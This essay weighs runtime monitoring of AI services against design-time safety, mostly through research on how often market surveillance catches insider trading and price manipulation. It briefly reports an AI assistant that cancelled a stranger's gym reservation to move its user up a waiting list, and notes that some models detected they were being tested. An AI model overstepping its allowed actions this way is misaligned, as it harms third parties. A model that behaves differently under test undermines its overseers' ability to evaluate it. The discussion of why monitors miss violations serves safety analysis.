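# When monitoring after release cannot make up for unsafe AI design

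## Monitoring after release and safety built into the design

In runtime monitoring, software or people check what an AI system and its users do while the system is in use. Design-time safety consists of the measures a developer takes before release to remove or reduce a danger. These measures determine what a model learns from, what it can do and what it can access. Most developers want both, but some release a product with a known weakness and rely on monitoring to catch the resulting harm. Whether that works depends mostly on how much of the harm monitoring catches and how soon.

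In the simplest example of monitoring, a company passes every answer from its chatbot through a classifier, a program that sorts text into safe and unsafe, before the user sees it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, gives this example and adds a second form of monitoring, watching for users who try to misuse the service.

In August 2026, news came out that an Australian man had asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (Axios, 2026) reported that the booking system had no safeguard against one customer cancelling another's reservation. The assistant used this gap to remove a stranger from the list and could not put the stranger back, according to ASD (2026), the Australian government's signals and cyber security agency. One design measure, checking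 that the person cancelling a reservation is the person who holds it, would have closed the gap for both AI assistants and people. Another is to give the assistant permission to book but not to cancel. ASD recommended limiting access in this way and having a human review and approve the agent's actions. Human review is runtime monitoring, and it helps only if the reviewer reads the request, sees what is wrong with it and refuses in time.

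In 2025 OpenAI described both built-in safeguards and monitoring in one product, o3 Operator, an agent that works a web browser for its user. Under rules OpenAI set in advance, Operator refuses the riskiest tasks and asks the user to confirm before it completes a transaction. A separate monitor checks the current screenshot and pauses the agent if it finds signs of prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions on a web page for the agent to follow. The confirmation rule falls between the two categories because the developer builds it in, but it only protects users if they read the question before agreeing.

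The word "monitoring" often covers more than checking for harm and misuse. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, uses it for any measurement of a system after release, including whether the servers stay up. The paper adds that the field's methods and vocabulary are still immature. The narrower meaning is the relevant one when a developer expects monitoring to make up for a flaw.

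### The order of safety measures

Safety engineers rank the things one can do about a danger. The US Department of Defense, in its standard *System Safety* (2012), lists five kinds of measure in order of decreasing effectiveness. Here they are, with the gym as an illustration:

1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing another design. (No customer can touch another customer's reservation.)
2. Alter the design so that an accident becomes less likely or less severe. (A cancelled place stays on hold for an hour, so staff can restore it.)
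3. Add engineered features that interrupt an accident as it unfolds. (Software freezes an account that starts cancelling bookings in bulk.)
4. Install detection and warning devices. (The gym's staff get an alert.)
5. Put up signs, write procedures, train people, hand out protective gear. (The gym asks customers to supervise their assistants.)

The order is to remove the danger first, then guard against it, then warn and watch. Where a monitor falls on the list depends on what happens after it detects something. A classifier that blocks an unsafe answer before anyone reads it belongs with the engineered features on the third step. One that sends an alert to a queue is a warning device, one step lower, and may not be a good one if the queue is long.

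Monitoring comes late in the order of safety measures because it is less reliable and takes more work than safe design. ISO (2003), the international standards body, gave the classic reason in a standard for machinery. A measure inherent in the machine is likely to keep working, whereas even well-designed guards fail or people get around them, and people do not always follow instructions. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, the workplace version from the US institute for occupational safety, emphasizes human effort. Removing a hazard protects workers without their having to do much, while procedures and protective gear take constant work from staff and supervisors. Monitoring an AI assistant likewise takes staff every day, and someone has to update the monitor when users change their tactics, whereas a permission the assistant never had needs no staff.

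NIOSH also notes that removing a hazard may be the simplest and cheapest option while a process is still being developed, but one of the hardest to fit into an existing process. Protective gear looks cheap at first but can become expensive over the years. A developer who skips the design work and plans to make repairs after release may therefore not save money.

*System Safety* reserves the category "Eliminated" for hazards that can no longer cause an accident, and under the department's rules, warnings and training cannot move a hazard into it. A hazard that could kill someone keeps at least a "Medium" risk rating even when the odds of an accident are below about one in a million, because the hazard is still there. With AI, monitoring may also be too slow. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists as a hazard a system that operates faster than its overseers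 can detect a problem and step in. The same list includes a design fault, an AI system with wider permissions than its task requires. Narrower permissions would reduce what can go wrong before the overseers step in, however long they take.

In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) apply the ranking to AI, starting with measures on the training data, then the model, then the surrounding system, which includes monitoring. They write that monitoring mainly supports "detection and escalation rather than direct risk reduction." It lowers the risk only if a signal leads soon enough to a response, such as a human review, a restriction on access or a return to an earlier version.

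The ranking comes from machine safety, though, and fits AI less well. It puts design first because built-in measures last, but some of those used in AI can be undone. Ziosi and colleagues report that attackers can easily bring back dangerous abilities that developers had suppressed with "unlearning" methods, which try to delete knowledge from a finished model. Some of what counts as safe design in AI is therefore closer to a removable guard on a machine. Early evidence suggests that filtering the training data may keep a model ignorant of complex scientific subjects, but it does not seem to work for simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Other built-in measures hold but cover very little. OpenAI describes one that stops an agent from leaking a user's data through the web addresses it opens. The company states that this does not guarantee that the page itself is trustworthy, and it keeps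 monitoring as a further layer.

Developers also cannot settle everything before release. Rao and colleagues note that tests take place in controlled settings, that the same input can produce different outputs, and that some models have detected that they were being tested. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, a survey of 262 papers on validating AI agents, add that an agent's behaviour can drift with its memory, its updates and the work around it, so evidence from before release becomes outdated. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, drew a harsher conclusion from the weakness of testing. He argued that advanced AI could do serious harm during development, so even a safety check at release, which comes before any post-release monitoring, may already be too late.

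These are good reasons to monitor an AI system after release, but weaker reasons to monitor it instead of fixing a flaw the developer already knows about.

### The steps of monitoring in markets and in AI services

For decades, stock exchanges and their regulators have run large market surveillance operations, using systems and staff to look for illegal trading. The two offences that matter most here are insider trading and closing price manipulation. Insider trading is illegal trading on important information that is not public. Closing price manipulation is buying or selling at the end of the day to move a security's official closing price, which others use to value funds and settle contracts.

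In the United States, much of the daily work of market surveillance falls to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers under the supervision of the federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *Equity Market Surveillance Today and the Path Ahead* (Cook, 2017), a speech by FINRA's president, describes the process. FINRA tracked each stock order from a broker's receipt of it to its completion and combined these records with data from the exchanges. On an average day in 2017, this came to 37 billion quotes, orders, trades and related events. More than 175 programs, which FINRA calls patterns, searched the data for suspicious conduct. A new pattern often took months to build and test, partly because analysts had to limit false positives. When a pattern produced an alert, analysts reviewed it. If their review supported the alert, FINRA could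 send examiners to the broker and then bring an enforcement case, or refer the matter to the SEC if the suspect was outside FINRA's jurisdiction. According to Markets Media, the SEC can then investigate, bring a civil case, and refer the matter to the Justice Department for criminal prosecution.

In *Prediction Market Surveillance*, DeNault, head of enforcement at the prediction market Kalshi, and Taylor, an accounting professor, describe two ways that surveillance programs look for insider trading. One starts from a sudden price move, say after the results of a drug trial, and looks for people whose trades shortly before it don't fit their own history. The other looks for people who win too often. They warn that neither approach transfers easily to prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. For example, someone who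 buys near-certain contracts at 98 cents will win almost every time without inside information.

An AI service has a matching step for nearly everything in this chain:

| Step | Stock market | AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Records of quotes, orders and trades | Logs of prompts, answers and agent actions |
| Alert | Patterns that flag unusual trading | Classifiers that flag unsafe text or suspicious use |
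| Review | Analysts, then examiners at the broker | Staff who read the flagged material |
| Action | Enforcement case, SEC investigation, prosecution | Blocked answer, restricted or banned account |
| Repair | New patterns, new trading rules | Changed model, narrower permissions, return to an earlier version |

The steps don't have to come in this order. A classifier can block an answer in the middle of a conversation without human review, whereas a prosecutor acts long after the trade. The bottom row also matters more for AI. Rao and colleagues want monitoring findings to feed back into the system's design. A developer who does this uses monitoring to find flaws and then removes them, rather than leaving them in place and catching their effects one at a time.

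### Counting what a monitor catches

Judging any of this requires four terms. To illustrate them, suppose a service handles 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are violations, such as attempts to get help with fraud.

*Prevalence* is the share of all events in which a violation occurs, whether or not anyone notices. Here it is 0.1 percent.

The *detection rate* is the share of violations that the monitor flags. If it flags 80 of the 100, the detection rate is 80 percent.

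A *false alarm* is an alert about harmless conduct. If the monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of the 99,900 harmless requests, it raises 999 false alarms. With the 80 real alerts, that makes 1,079, so only about one in thirteen alerts is real.

The *catch rate* is the share of violations that someone or something both detects and acts on. Suppose no answer gets blocked automatically, and the staff have time for 540 alerts a day, half the pile, which they pick at random. They will find about 40 of the 80 real ones. If they act on all 40, the catch rate is 40 percent, half the detection rate. (In the market studies, a catch means that the authorities detected a violation and prosecuted it.)

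When a monitor flags more violations, the staff who review its alerts can end up catching fewer. If the developer makes the monitor more sensitive, so that it flags 95 of the 100 violations but also 3 percent of the harmless requests, it produces 3,092 alerts. The same staff read about a sixth of them and catch 17 violations, down from 40. A team that reads the most suspicious alerts first will do better than this, but the problem remains whenever violations are rare and reviewers are few.

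The developer of this service would also not know most of these numbers. She sees only her alerts and the cases her staff confirmed, not the 20 violations that the monitor never flagged, so she cannot work out her detection rate from her own records. She also cannot learn much from a fall in alerts. In April 2016 FINRA began to send brokers reports on layering, in which a trader fakes demand by entering orders he does not mean to execute, and Cook reported that a year later FINRA's alerts for it were down 82 percent. Cook's explanation, that some brokers had not known what was passing through their firms, is plausible, but alerts would also fall if the traders had learned to stay under the threshold.

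### Can a high catch rate stand in for a safe design?

In the example, suppose the developer could remove the weakness behind 90 of the 100 violations. That would leave ten, even with no monitoring. To get down to ten by monitoring alone, she would have to catch 90 percent of violations before they did harm. Monitoring can also prevent violations through deterrence, when people hold back for fear of being caught and punished. With enough deterrence, a modest catch rate might do. Whether monitoring can make up for an unsafe design therefore depends on how high catch rates get in practice and on what a catch accomplishes.

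Markets are a good test of surveillance, which has had about as fair a chance there as it will get anywhere. It has had some fifty years to develop, by DeNault and Taylor's count, and its records are close to complete. FINRA's *Insider Trading Detection* (2024) describes a program that monitors all trading in stocks, options and bonds around important news and sends hundreds of referrals a year to the SEC and law enforcement. The authorities behind it can fine people and send them to prison. Economists have also estimated how many violations go uncaught, and they find that most do. For AI services, there is usually no such estimate.

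The comparison is imperfect because an AI developer has some advantages over a market regulator and some disadvantages. A developer can block an act before it takes effect and change the system that produced it, which no regulator can do to a trader. But a banned user can open a new account, and a developer can't monitor the copies of an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run) that other people are running. A court can also order a trader to repay profits, while money can't make up for some of the harm that AI systems might do.

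## How much insider trading and manipulation is caught

The SEC prosecutes about 50 insider trading cases a year, and for a long time there was almost no other evidence of how common the offence is. Patel and Putniņš (2021), in *How much insider trading happens in stock markets?*, cite conflicting views from two officials. John Shad, then chairman of the SEC, suggested in 1986 that fraud affected a fraction of 1 percent of securities transactions. In 2014 Preet Bharara, a federal prosecutor in New York, called insider trading "rampant." Fifty cases a year is consistent with either view, since a low count can result from little insider trading or from poor detection.

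The direct way to estimate how much a monitor misses is to closely examine a random sample of what it let through. The AI service in the earlier example could do this, but its monitor missed only 20 violations among some 98,900 unflagged requests, so staff would have to read about 50,000 requests to find ten. Sampling hardly works in a stock market, because the record of a trade doesn't show what the trader knew or intended. Economists have had to infer the number of undetected violations from the ones that were prosecuted.

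### Two equations, one visible outcome

Their main tool is detection-controlled estimation, which the economist Jonathan Feinstein developed around 1990 and applied to safety violations at nuclear power plants and to tax evasion. It describes each event, say a takeover announcement, with two equations:

Violation: Y₁ = β₁x₁ + ε₁

Detection, given a violation: Y₂ = β₂x₂ + ε₂

Someone trades illegally before the announcement if Y₁ is above zero. If that happens, the authorities detect and prosecute it if Y₂ is above zero. Here x₁ stands for facts that make illegal trading more or less tempting, such as how far the news will move the price, and x₂ for facts that make it easier or harder to catch. The β's are the weights of those facts, and the ε's cover everything the researcher can't observe. If the ε's follow a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly fat tails), each equation turns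 into a probability:

V = 1 / (1 + e^(−β₁x₁)) and D = 1 / (1 + e^(−β₂x₂))

V is the chance of a violation, and D is the chance that the authorities catch it. Nobody can observe V or D, so researchers see only whether a prosecution followed. The method assumes that nobody prosecutes the innocent, so the probability of a prosecution is V × D. The probability of no prosecution is 1 − V × D, which covers both honest trading and unpunished violations. A computer then searches for the weights that make the actual pattern of prosecutions most probable.

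The two equations have to be estimated jointly because only the product V × D, the rate of violations that are caught, can be observed. If prosecutions follow 1 percent of announcements, insiders may have traded before 2 percent of them and been caught half the time, or before 20 percent and been caught one time in twenty. Pollsters can model refusals first and correct the results afterwards because they know who didn't answer the survey, but regulators can't do the same because they don't know which violations they missed.

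We can separate V from D using instruments, which are facts that belong in only one of the equations. Some good instruments come from timing. An insider has to decide before the news is out whether to trade, without knowing how strangely the share price will behave in the last day before the announcement or how many cases prosecutors will bring over the following year. Both can affect the chance of getting caught. If prosecutions are more common where such facts point to easy detection, the difference must come from D.

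Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2014), in *Stock Price Manipulation*, illustrate the reasoning with an invented population of 100 people, half with a high IQ and half with a low one. Each half contains ten manipulators, so the true rate is 20 percent regardless of IQ. Manipulators are less averse to risk than everyone else. Those with a high IQ are better at hiding their manipulation, so the authorities catch only one of the ten, compared with nine of the ten with a low IQ.

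| | Low IQ | High IQ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| People with low risk aversion | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Actual manipulators | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Manipulators caught | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Corrected estimate | 9 | 9 | 18 |

Someone who looks only at the prosecutions will conclude that 10 percent of people are manipulators, half the true rate, and that a low IQ makes people nine times as likely to become one. The correction starts with the low-IQ half, where detection seems to work. Nine of the ten people there with low risk aversion were manipulators. The high-IQ half also contains ten people with low risk aversion. If the same 90 percent rate applies to them, nine are manipulators, and the authorities missed eight. The corrected total is 18, with nine in each half, so the false effect of IQ disappears.

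Here, IQ is an instrument for detection and risk aversion is an instrument for violation. The researcher has to know which equation each variable belongs in, but not the size or even the direction of its effect. The full method also combines the example's two steps into one, so information about who is likely to manipulate improves the estimates of detection, and vice versa.

The example gives 18 manipulators instead of 20 because its prosecutions fit both totals equally well. The total is 18 if the authorities catch every manipulator with a low IQ, and 20 if they catch nine in ten of them. The instruments show that detection is nine times better in one group than in the other, but not how good it is in the better group. Unless the data include a group in which the authorities catch practically everyone, the real estimates depend on the assumed shape of the probability curves to determine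 that level. The method is therefore more reliable for showing where undetected crime is concentrated than for estimating how much of it there is.

### Closing prices

Comerton-Forde and Putniņš applied the method to closing price manipulation. They searched for every case that US and Canadian regulators brought between 1997 and 2009, and found 184 instances with complete data, each covering one stock on one day. The stocks traded on four exchanges, two in New York and two in Canada. For comparison, they used about 1.25 million other stock-days on the same exchanges, from the month before each manipulation.

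Their model distinguishes two ways of detecting manipulation. Surveillance software may flag the trading itself, or investigators may find it later while going through a known manipulator's records or following up a complaint. Investigators could only have found some of the 184 instances indirectly, because the manipulator failed to raise the price that day. The instruments for detection include an unusual price move at the end of the day, lopsided buying, and a price that falls back the next morning.

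They estimate that manipulators had interfered with 1.14 percent of closing prices, or 1.08 percent in a simpler version with a single detection equation. On an exchange with 2,000 stocks, that would be more than 20 manipulated closing prices a day. Prosecuted cases accounted for 0.004 percent of closing prices. For every instance that led to a prosecution, they estimate that another 308 to 326 did not.

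The main weakness of the study is that all 184 instances came from eight legal cases. In one, fund managers pushed up several stocks at the ends of reporting periods to improve their results, and in another, a large shareholder wanted to influence the price of an acquisition. Each case supplied 23 instances on average, often of the same people doing the same thing, so the study has much less independent evidence than 184 suggests. The sample also depends on which cases regulators chose to prosecute. If they happened to go after repeat offenders with a certain style, the model will have learned to recognize that style. It can account for other kinds of manipulators only as far as they resemble those in the eight cases.

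Comerton-Forde and Putniņš tested for this. When they allowed for the links between instances from the same case, most of their variables stayed statistically significant. They also left out each legal case in turn, fitted the model to the other seven, and tested how well it identified the closing prices in the missing case. Given one prosecuted closing price and one other, the model would rank the prosecuted one higher about 90 percent of the time.

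That test is demanding, but it only checks the product V × D. A model can accurately identify closing prices that end in prosecution and still be wrong about how many other manipulated prices there are, because ten times as much manipulation with a tenth of the detection would produce the same prosecutions. They also tried four other error distributions and report that the effects of most variables hardly changed, which gives more support to their findings about where manipulation happens than to the 1 percent estimate. They warn of model error that is hard to quantify and hope that others will estimate the same thing by other methods. The data are also getting old, since the last manipulation in the sample dates from 2005.

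### Insider trading before takeovers and earnings reports

For insider trading the evidence is broader. Patel and Putniņš collected the US civil and criminal cases filed from 2000 to 2017 and kept those about the two commonest kinds of inside information, takeovers and quarterly earnings. That left 453 cases, concerning announcements made between 1996 and 2016. They fitted the two-equation model to each kind separately. (The figures here come from the December 2021 version. The paper appears to have remained a working paper, while the closing price study came out in the *Review of Finance*.)

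| | Takeovers | Earnings announcements |
|---|---|---|
| All announcements | 6,712 | 162,677 |
| With prosecuted insider trading | 365 (5.44%) | 88 (0.05%) |
| Estimated prevalence of insider trading | 19.76% | 5.07% |
| 95% confidence interval | 16.17 to 22.84% | 3.12 to 8.90% |
| Average chance of detection and prosecution | 13.75% | 14.26% |
| 95% confidence interval | 12.02 to 15.78% | 11.10 to 16.63% |

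Insiders traded illegally before about one in five takeovers and one in 20 earnings announcements. Takeovers come as a surprise and usually raise the target's share price sharply, so advance knowledge of a takeover is worth more than advance knowledge of earnings.

Both insider trading and the chance of getting caught seem to have risen over the period, though not steadily. For takeovers, the estimated prevalence of insider trading rose from about 10 percent in 1996 to 25 percent in 2007, dropped to 15.5 percent during the financial crisis, and was 21 percent in 2016. The chance of getting caught rose from 5 percent to 30 percent between 1996 and 2007, then fell to around 10 percent in the crisis. For earnings announcements, it rose from under 3 percent before 2003 to about 35 percent after 2010, when the SEC had begun to pay whistleblowers. Patel and Putniņš did not measure each year separately.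 They estimated one set of weights for the whole period and applied it to each year's trading conditions, enforcement budgets and other factors. A year with a bigger budget therefore gets a higher estimated catch rate partly because the model's weights link bigger budgets to a higher chance of detection.

One of their instruments looks doubtful. They assume that a stock's liquidity, meaning how easily people can trade it without moving the price, affects the temptation to trade but not the chance of getting caught. Yet they also argue that insiders prefer liquid stocks because it is easier to hide there. When they dropped their variables one at a time, the takeover estimates averaged 21 percent for prevalence and 14 percent for the chance of getting caught, much as before. Allowing liquidity to affect detection as well would have been a tougher test. Other changes to the variables left the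 averages unchanged but widened the range, with a confidence interval of 12 to 35 percent for the chance of getting caught trading before a takeover.

Patel and Putniņš also compared the takeovers that the model rates as likely to involve insider trading with those it rates as unlikely. In the five days before the announcement, share prices rose by 2.8 percent in the likely group and 4.6 percent in the unlikely group, and the extra trading volume was also smaller in the likely group. If the ratings are right, one would expect the opposite. They attribute the result to the likely group consisting of much smaller firms. That may be so, but it makes the test hard to count as support for the model. The same comparison for earnings announcements did show more extra volume in the likely group.

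### One in seven, or more than one in four?

Patel and Putniņš estimate that about 15 percent of insider trading is caught, and 13.75 percent, or about one in seven cases, for takeovers. Their own counts suggest a rate about twice as high for takeovers. If insiders traded before 19.76 percent of the 6,712 takeovers, they did so in about 1,326, and the authorities prosecuted insider trading in 365 of those, or 28 percent.

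Part of the gap comes from what the 14 percent is an average of. It is the chance of getting caught averaged over all takeovers, including the many where insider trading was unlikely in the first place. To get the share of actual violations that end in prosecution, the takeovers with more insider trading have to count for more. Suppose that there are 100 takeovers of two kinds:

- In 50 of them, the chance of insider trading is 30 percent, and the chance of catching it is 20 percent. That makes 15 violations and 3 prosecutions.
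- In the other 50, the chance of insider trading is 10 percent, and the chance of catching it is 8 percent. That makes 5 violations and 0.4 prosecutions.

In this example, the average chance of getting caught is 14 percent, but the authorities prosecute 3.4 of the 20 violations, or 17 percent. The real model seems to have a similar gap. Multiplying its two averages gives 2.7 percent, but Patel and Putniņš say it predicts prosecutions in about 3 to 4 percent of takeovers. That fits a model in which the chance of getting caught tends to be higher where insider trading is more likely.

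The rest of the gap is an error in the model's predictions. The model predicts prosecutions in 3 to 4 percent of takeovers, but the actual figure was 5.44 percent. Patel and Putniņš consider this close, but it means the model underestimates either the catch rate or the prevalence, and the data don't show which. If the prevalence estimate of 1,326 violations is right, the true catch rate is 28 percent, and if there were more violations, it is lower. For takeovers, a range of 14 to 28 percent is therefore a better summary than 14 percent.

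For earnings announcements, the same division gives the opposite result, by a wide margin. If insiders traded before 5.07 percent of the 162,677 announcements, they did so about 8,250 times, and the authorities prosecuted 88 of those cases, or roughly 1 percent. A catch rate of 14 percent would have produced almost 1,200 prosecutions. Multiplying the two averages predicts prosecutions for 0.72 percent of all announcements, about 13 times the actual 0.05 percent, though Patel and Putniņš call the two rates close because both are below 1 percent.

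The sampling may be part of the cause. To keep the computing manageable, Patel and Putniņš ran the model on all the prosecuted announcements plus nine times as many others, so prosecuted ones made up 10 percent of the data instead of 0.05 percent. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš weighted their observations to correct a similar imbalance, but the formula Patel and Putniņš give for their estimates contains no such weights. The takeover sample has a milder form of the same imbalance, yet the model predicts too few prosecutions there, so the sampling can't be the whole explanation. Still, the 14 percent estimate for earnings announcements deserves much less trust than its narrow confidence interval suggests.

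### Counting suspicious trades instead

Another approach is to look for trades that only an insider would be likely to make, whether or not they led to a court case. In *Informed Options Trading prior to Takeover Announcements*, Augustin, Brenner and Subrahmanyam (2017) did this for 1,859 US takeovers between 1996 and 2012, using trades in options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share at a set price. An option to buy shares in a takeover target costs little and can multiply in value once the bid becomes public.

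In the 30 days before the announcement, 467 of the takeovers, or 25 percent, had unusually heavy options trading. The threshold was the usual 5 percent level of statistical significance, so about 93 takeovers would have crossed it by chance. Augustin and his colleagues then set aside takeovers that had already been in the news, those where the shares themselves had traded unusually, and those where an activist investor had just disclosed a large stake. That left 236, or 13 percent of all takeovers, with heavy options trading that public information didn't seem to explain.

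The SEC had gone to court over insider trading in about 8 percent of all the takeovers. The share was 9 percent (43 takeovers) for the 467 with unusual options trading and 10 percent (24) for the 236 unexplained ones, so litigation was barely more likely when options trading looked suspicious. Augustin and colleagues favour the explanation that regulators overlook a useful signal. They point out that the illegal options trades in court records look much like the unusual trades in their sample, with the same kinds of contract and similar timing. Another explanation is that unusual options trading isn't a very good sign of a crime. Roughly 100 of the litigated takeovers showed none of it, although insiders in some of those will have bought only shares.

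Patel and Putniņš's estimate of 20 percent of takeovers falls between the 13 and 25 percent figures. This is somewhat reassuring because the two methods have little in common. Patel and Putniņš extrapolate from proven cases to similar unproven ones, while the other method identifies unusual trades without proving that they were insider trading.

### Polymarket

The newest estimates are of this second type and concern prediction markets. Polymarket records trades on a blockchain, a public ledger that identifies each account, or wallet, by a code instead of a name, so anyone can monitor trading from the outside. Shortly before US and Israeli forces struck Iran on 28 February 2026, six new wallets bet on a strike by that date and together made about $1.2 million.

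To see whether such cases formed a pattern, Mitts and Ofir (2026), in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, screened more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each pairing of a wallet and a market on five signals:

- how large the bet was compared with other people's bets
- how large it was compared with the same trader's other bets
- how profitable it was
- how shortly before the event it came
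- how far the trader bet in one direction only

Mitts and Ofir flagged 210,718 pairs. The flagged traders won 69.9 percent of the time, far more often than chance would explain, and made about $143 million in abnormal profit. Mitts and Ofir consider this sum almost certainly a lower bound, because they looked only at purchases, left out positions under $500, and could not detect insiders who deliberately kept their bets small.

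The estimate could also be too high. Nechepurenko (2026) notes in *ForesightFlow* that two of the signals, profit and closeness to the outcome, are known only afterwards. A screen that selects partly on profit will flag lucky winners too, so a high win rate among flagged traders is weaker evidence than it looks. Mitts and Ofir did compare their 69.9 percent win rate with results from randomly shuffled data, but its strength as evidence depends on how well that comparison accounts for the selection. The average profit is also less than $700 a pair, so the typical flagged bet has little in common with the bets on Iran.

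The deeper objection is that informed trading need not be illegal. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) explains that insider trading under US securities law requires the breach of a duty of trust and confidence. Someone who knows more than the market because of better research has not breached that duty. Trading data can show that a person had an advantage, but not whether the person obtained or used it in breach of a duty. Mitts concedes much of this in a Columbia Law School interview, *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, where he calls the analysis "just a statistical screen" and says that many cases of informed trading concern elections. Some of those traders had built county-by-county models of the 2024 presidential race. He correctly counts the results as nonpublic information, although nobody had stolen them.

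Macey and Enriques go further and argue that well-informed bets usually help a prediction market, since accurate prices are the only thing it produces. Mitts and Ofir reply, in effect, that the profits come at the expense of ordinary bettors who don't have the information, and that in the worst cases the information is a military secret. Whichever side is right about policy, the $143 million can't be treated as the proceeds of crime.

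*Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, avoids the problem of selecting on profit. It counts how many bets won among all those of at least $2,500 on an outcome that the market gave a chance of 35 percent or less. Across all of Polymarket 14 percent won, about what one would expect. In markets on military and defence matters 52 percent won, which is hard to explain by careful reading of the news. The collective is still cautious about this result. Long shots also did well in the markets on the 2024 election, because most people had underestimated Donald Trump's chances, and many military bets concern the same few events. Before the US strike on Iran in June 2025, traders placed 19 such bets in three markets that all depended on that strike. As with the eight legal cases behind the closing price study, there are fewer independent events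 than bets.

None of this gives a catch rate for prediction markets. According to Macey and Enriques, federal prosecutors brought the first US criminal case over insider trading in a prediction market in April 2026, against an Army master sergeant, and another the next month against a Google engineer. Dividing these two prosecutions by the 210,718 flagged pairs would not show how much is caught, because no one knows how many of the pairs involved a crime.

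According to Alpha Architect's summary, Hvide and Nielsen (2026) found that executives below the top level earned about 2.5 percent more than expected in the six months after they bought their own company's stock. That suggests inside knowledge, but this study also doesn't show how many of them broke the law or how many the authorities caught.

### Detection and prosecution

The stock market catch rates count only prosecutions. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš couldn't estimate detection separately from prosecution because they had no data on anything that affects one but not the other. Regulators told them that a significant share of the manipulation regulators detect never reaches court, and that sometimes they only warn the trader. For insider trading, Patel and Putniņš report that from 2003 on, the US authorities opened between 776 and 980 informal inquiries a year that did not lead to prosecution,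 against about 50 prosecutions. If only a third of those suspicions were correct, the authorities noticed several times as many violations as they prosecuted.

The fair comparison for markets' 14 or 28 percent is therefore an AI service's catch rate, 40 percent in the earlier example, rather than its detection rate of 80 percent.

In another respect, the insider trading figures overstate how much is caught, because Patel and Putniņš count announcements rather than people. If five people traded on news of the same takeover and prosecutors charged one of them, they count the takeover as caught.

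Most manipulation of closing prices would go unprosecuted even if the estimate were far too high. If manipulation were ten times rarer than Comerton-Forde and Putniņš estimate, about 31 instances would still go unprosecuted for each one in court. The takeover estimate leaves less room for error. The authorities would have prosecuted more than half of the violations if insiders had traded before fewer than 11 percent of takeovers. That is well below the main estimate of 20 percent and its confidence interval, and a little below the 13 percent of takeovers with unexplained options trading. In one set of robustness checks, however, the interval reaches down to 9 percent.

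## Why market surveillance misses most violations

A market violation can escape at any of four steps: alert, review, investigation or prosecution. If each step passes on 60 percent of the real violations that reach it, 13 percent (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) end in prosecution, which is close to the lower estimate for insider trading before takeovers. The 60 percent is invented, because researchers haven't managed to measure the steps separately, but the example shows that the overall catch rate can be low even when no single step works badly.

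FINRA has described a case in which every step worked. Tyler Loudon's wife, a lawyer at BP, was working from home on its purchase of TravelCenters of America. Loudon overheard her calls, bought 46,000 shares in the target without telling her, and made $1.76 million when the deal was announced. The trading records showed his purchases but not his marriage or what he had overheard. FINRA's staff fill such gaps by hand. They start from the announcement, narrow sometimes millions of trades down to the most suspicious accounts, and look for links between the account holders and the people who knew about the deal. When FINRA asked BP about the wife's role, she confronted her husband, and he confessed to her. The size of his purchase and his marriage to someone working on the deal helped FINRA find him.

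### Violations that raise no alert

Surveillance departments set their own thresholds, but according to Comerton-Forde and Putniņš, all their alerting systems look for unusual prices and volumes. A manipulator who pushes a share up 4 percent in the last minutes of the day has a good chance of triggering an alert, but the chance is much smaller if he buys just enough to hold the price steady when it would otherwise have fallen, because the fall he prevented never appears in the data.

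Comerton-Forde and Putniņš used their model to rank stock-days (one stock on one trading day) by how likely manipulation was. They estimate that a manipulation in the top 1 percent had a 0.06 percent chance of direct detection, meaning that surveillance software flags the trading and a prosecution follows. On the other stock-days, the chance would have been 4.5 percent, or 75 times as high. The gap was even wider for indirect detection, which happens through a complaint or the investigation of another trade. Those chances were 0.00002 percent and 5.6 percent. So manipulation seems to be most common where regulators are least likely to find it.

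One explanation for the missed violations is that manipulators conceal what they do. Because the penalties are severe, they trade less aggressively than they could and change the timing of their orders. They also seem to choose their stocks carefully. A 20 percent increase in stock-specific volatility is associated with about 9 percent less manipulation, possibly because volatile prices are more likely to trigger an alert, though they also make the scheme riskier for the manipulator. Manipulation is more common in stocks that few analysts follow, where other traders find it hard to tell whether an aggressive buyer knows something or is only pushing up the price.

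Concealment is probably not the whole explanation. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš report that end-of-day trading on the 1 percent of stock-days most likely to involve manipulation did not differ significantly from trading on other days. If so, differences in trading can't explain much of a 75-fold gap. In their model, the chance of detection also depends on the regulator's budget and on the exchange, and manipulation is more likely when the budget is small. Some manipulators may therefore be hiding their trades, and others may be trading where regulators have little money to look for them.

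### One alert in six

Suppose the software were far better than these estimates imply, and flagged 90 percent of manipulated closing prices and only 5 percent of clean ones. An exchange with 2,000 stocks produces a million closing prices in about two years. If manipulators affect 1.1 percent of them, in line with the closing price study, 11,000 are manipulated and 989,000 are clean. The software flags 9,900 of the manipulated prices and 49,450 of the clean ones, so only about one in six of its roughly 59,000 alerts is correct.

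In general, if p is the prevalence, d the detection rate and f the share of clean events that the software flags by mistake, then

share of alerts that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

When violations are rare, a better detection rate hardly improves this share. Flagging all 11,000 bad closing prices instead of 9,900 would only raise it from 17 to 18 percent. The prevalence and the rate of mistakes matter much more, as these results for a million closing prices and a detection rate of 90 percent show:

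| Prevalence | Clean prices flagged | Right alerts | False alarms | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 5% | 9,900 | 49,450 | 1 in 6 |
| 1.1% | 1% | 9,900 | 9,890 | 1 in 2 |
| 0.11% | 5% | 990 | 49,945 | 1 in 51 |
| 0.11% | 1% | 990 | 9,989 | 1 in 11 |

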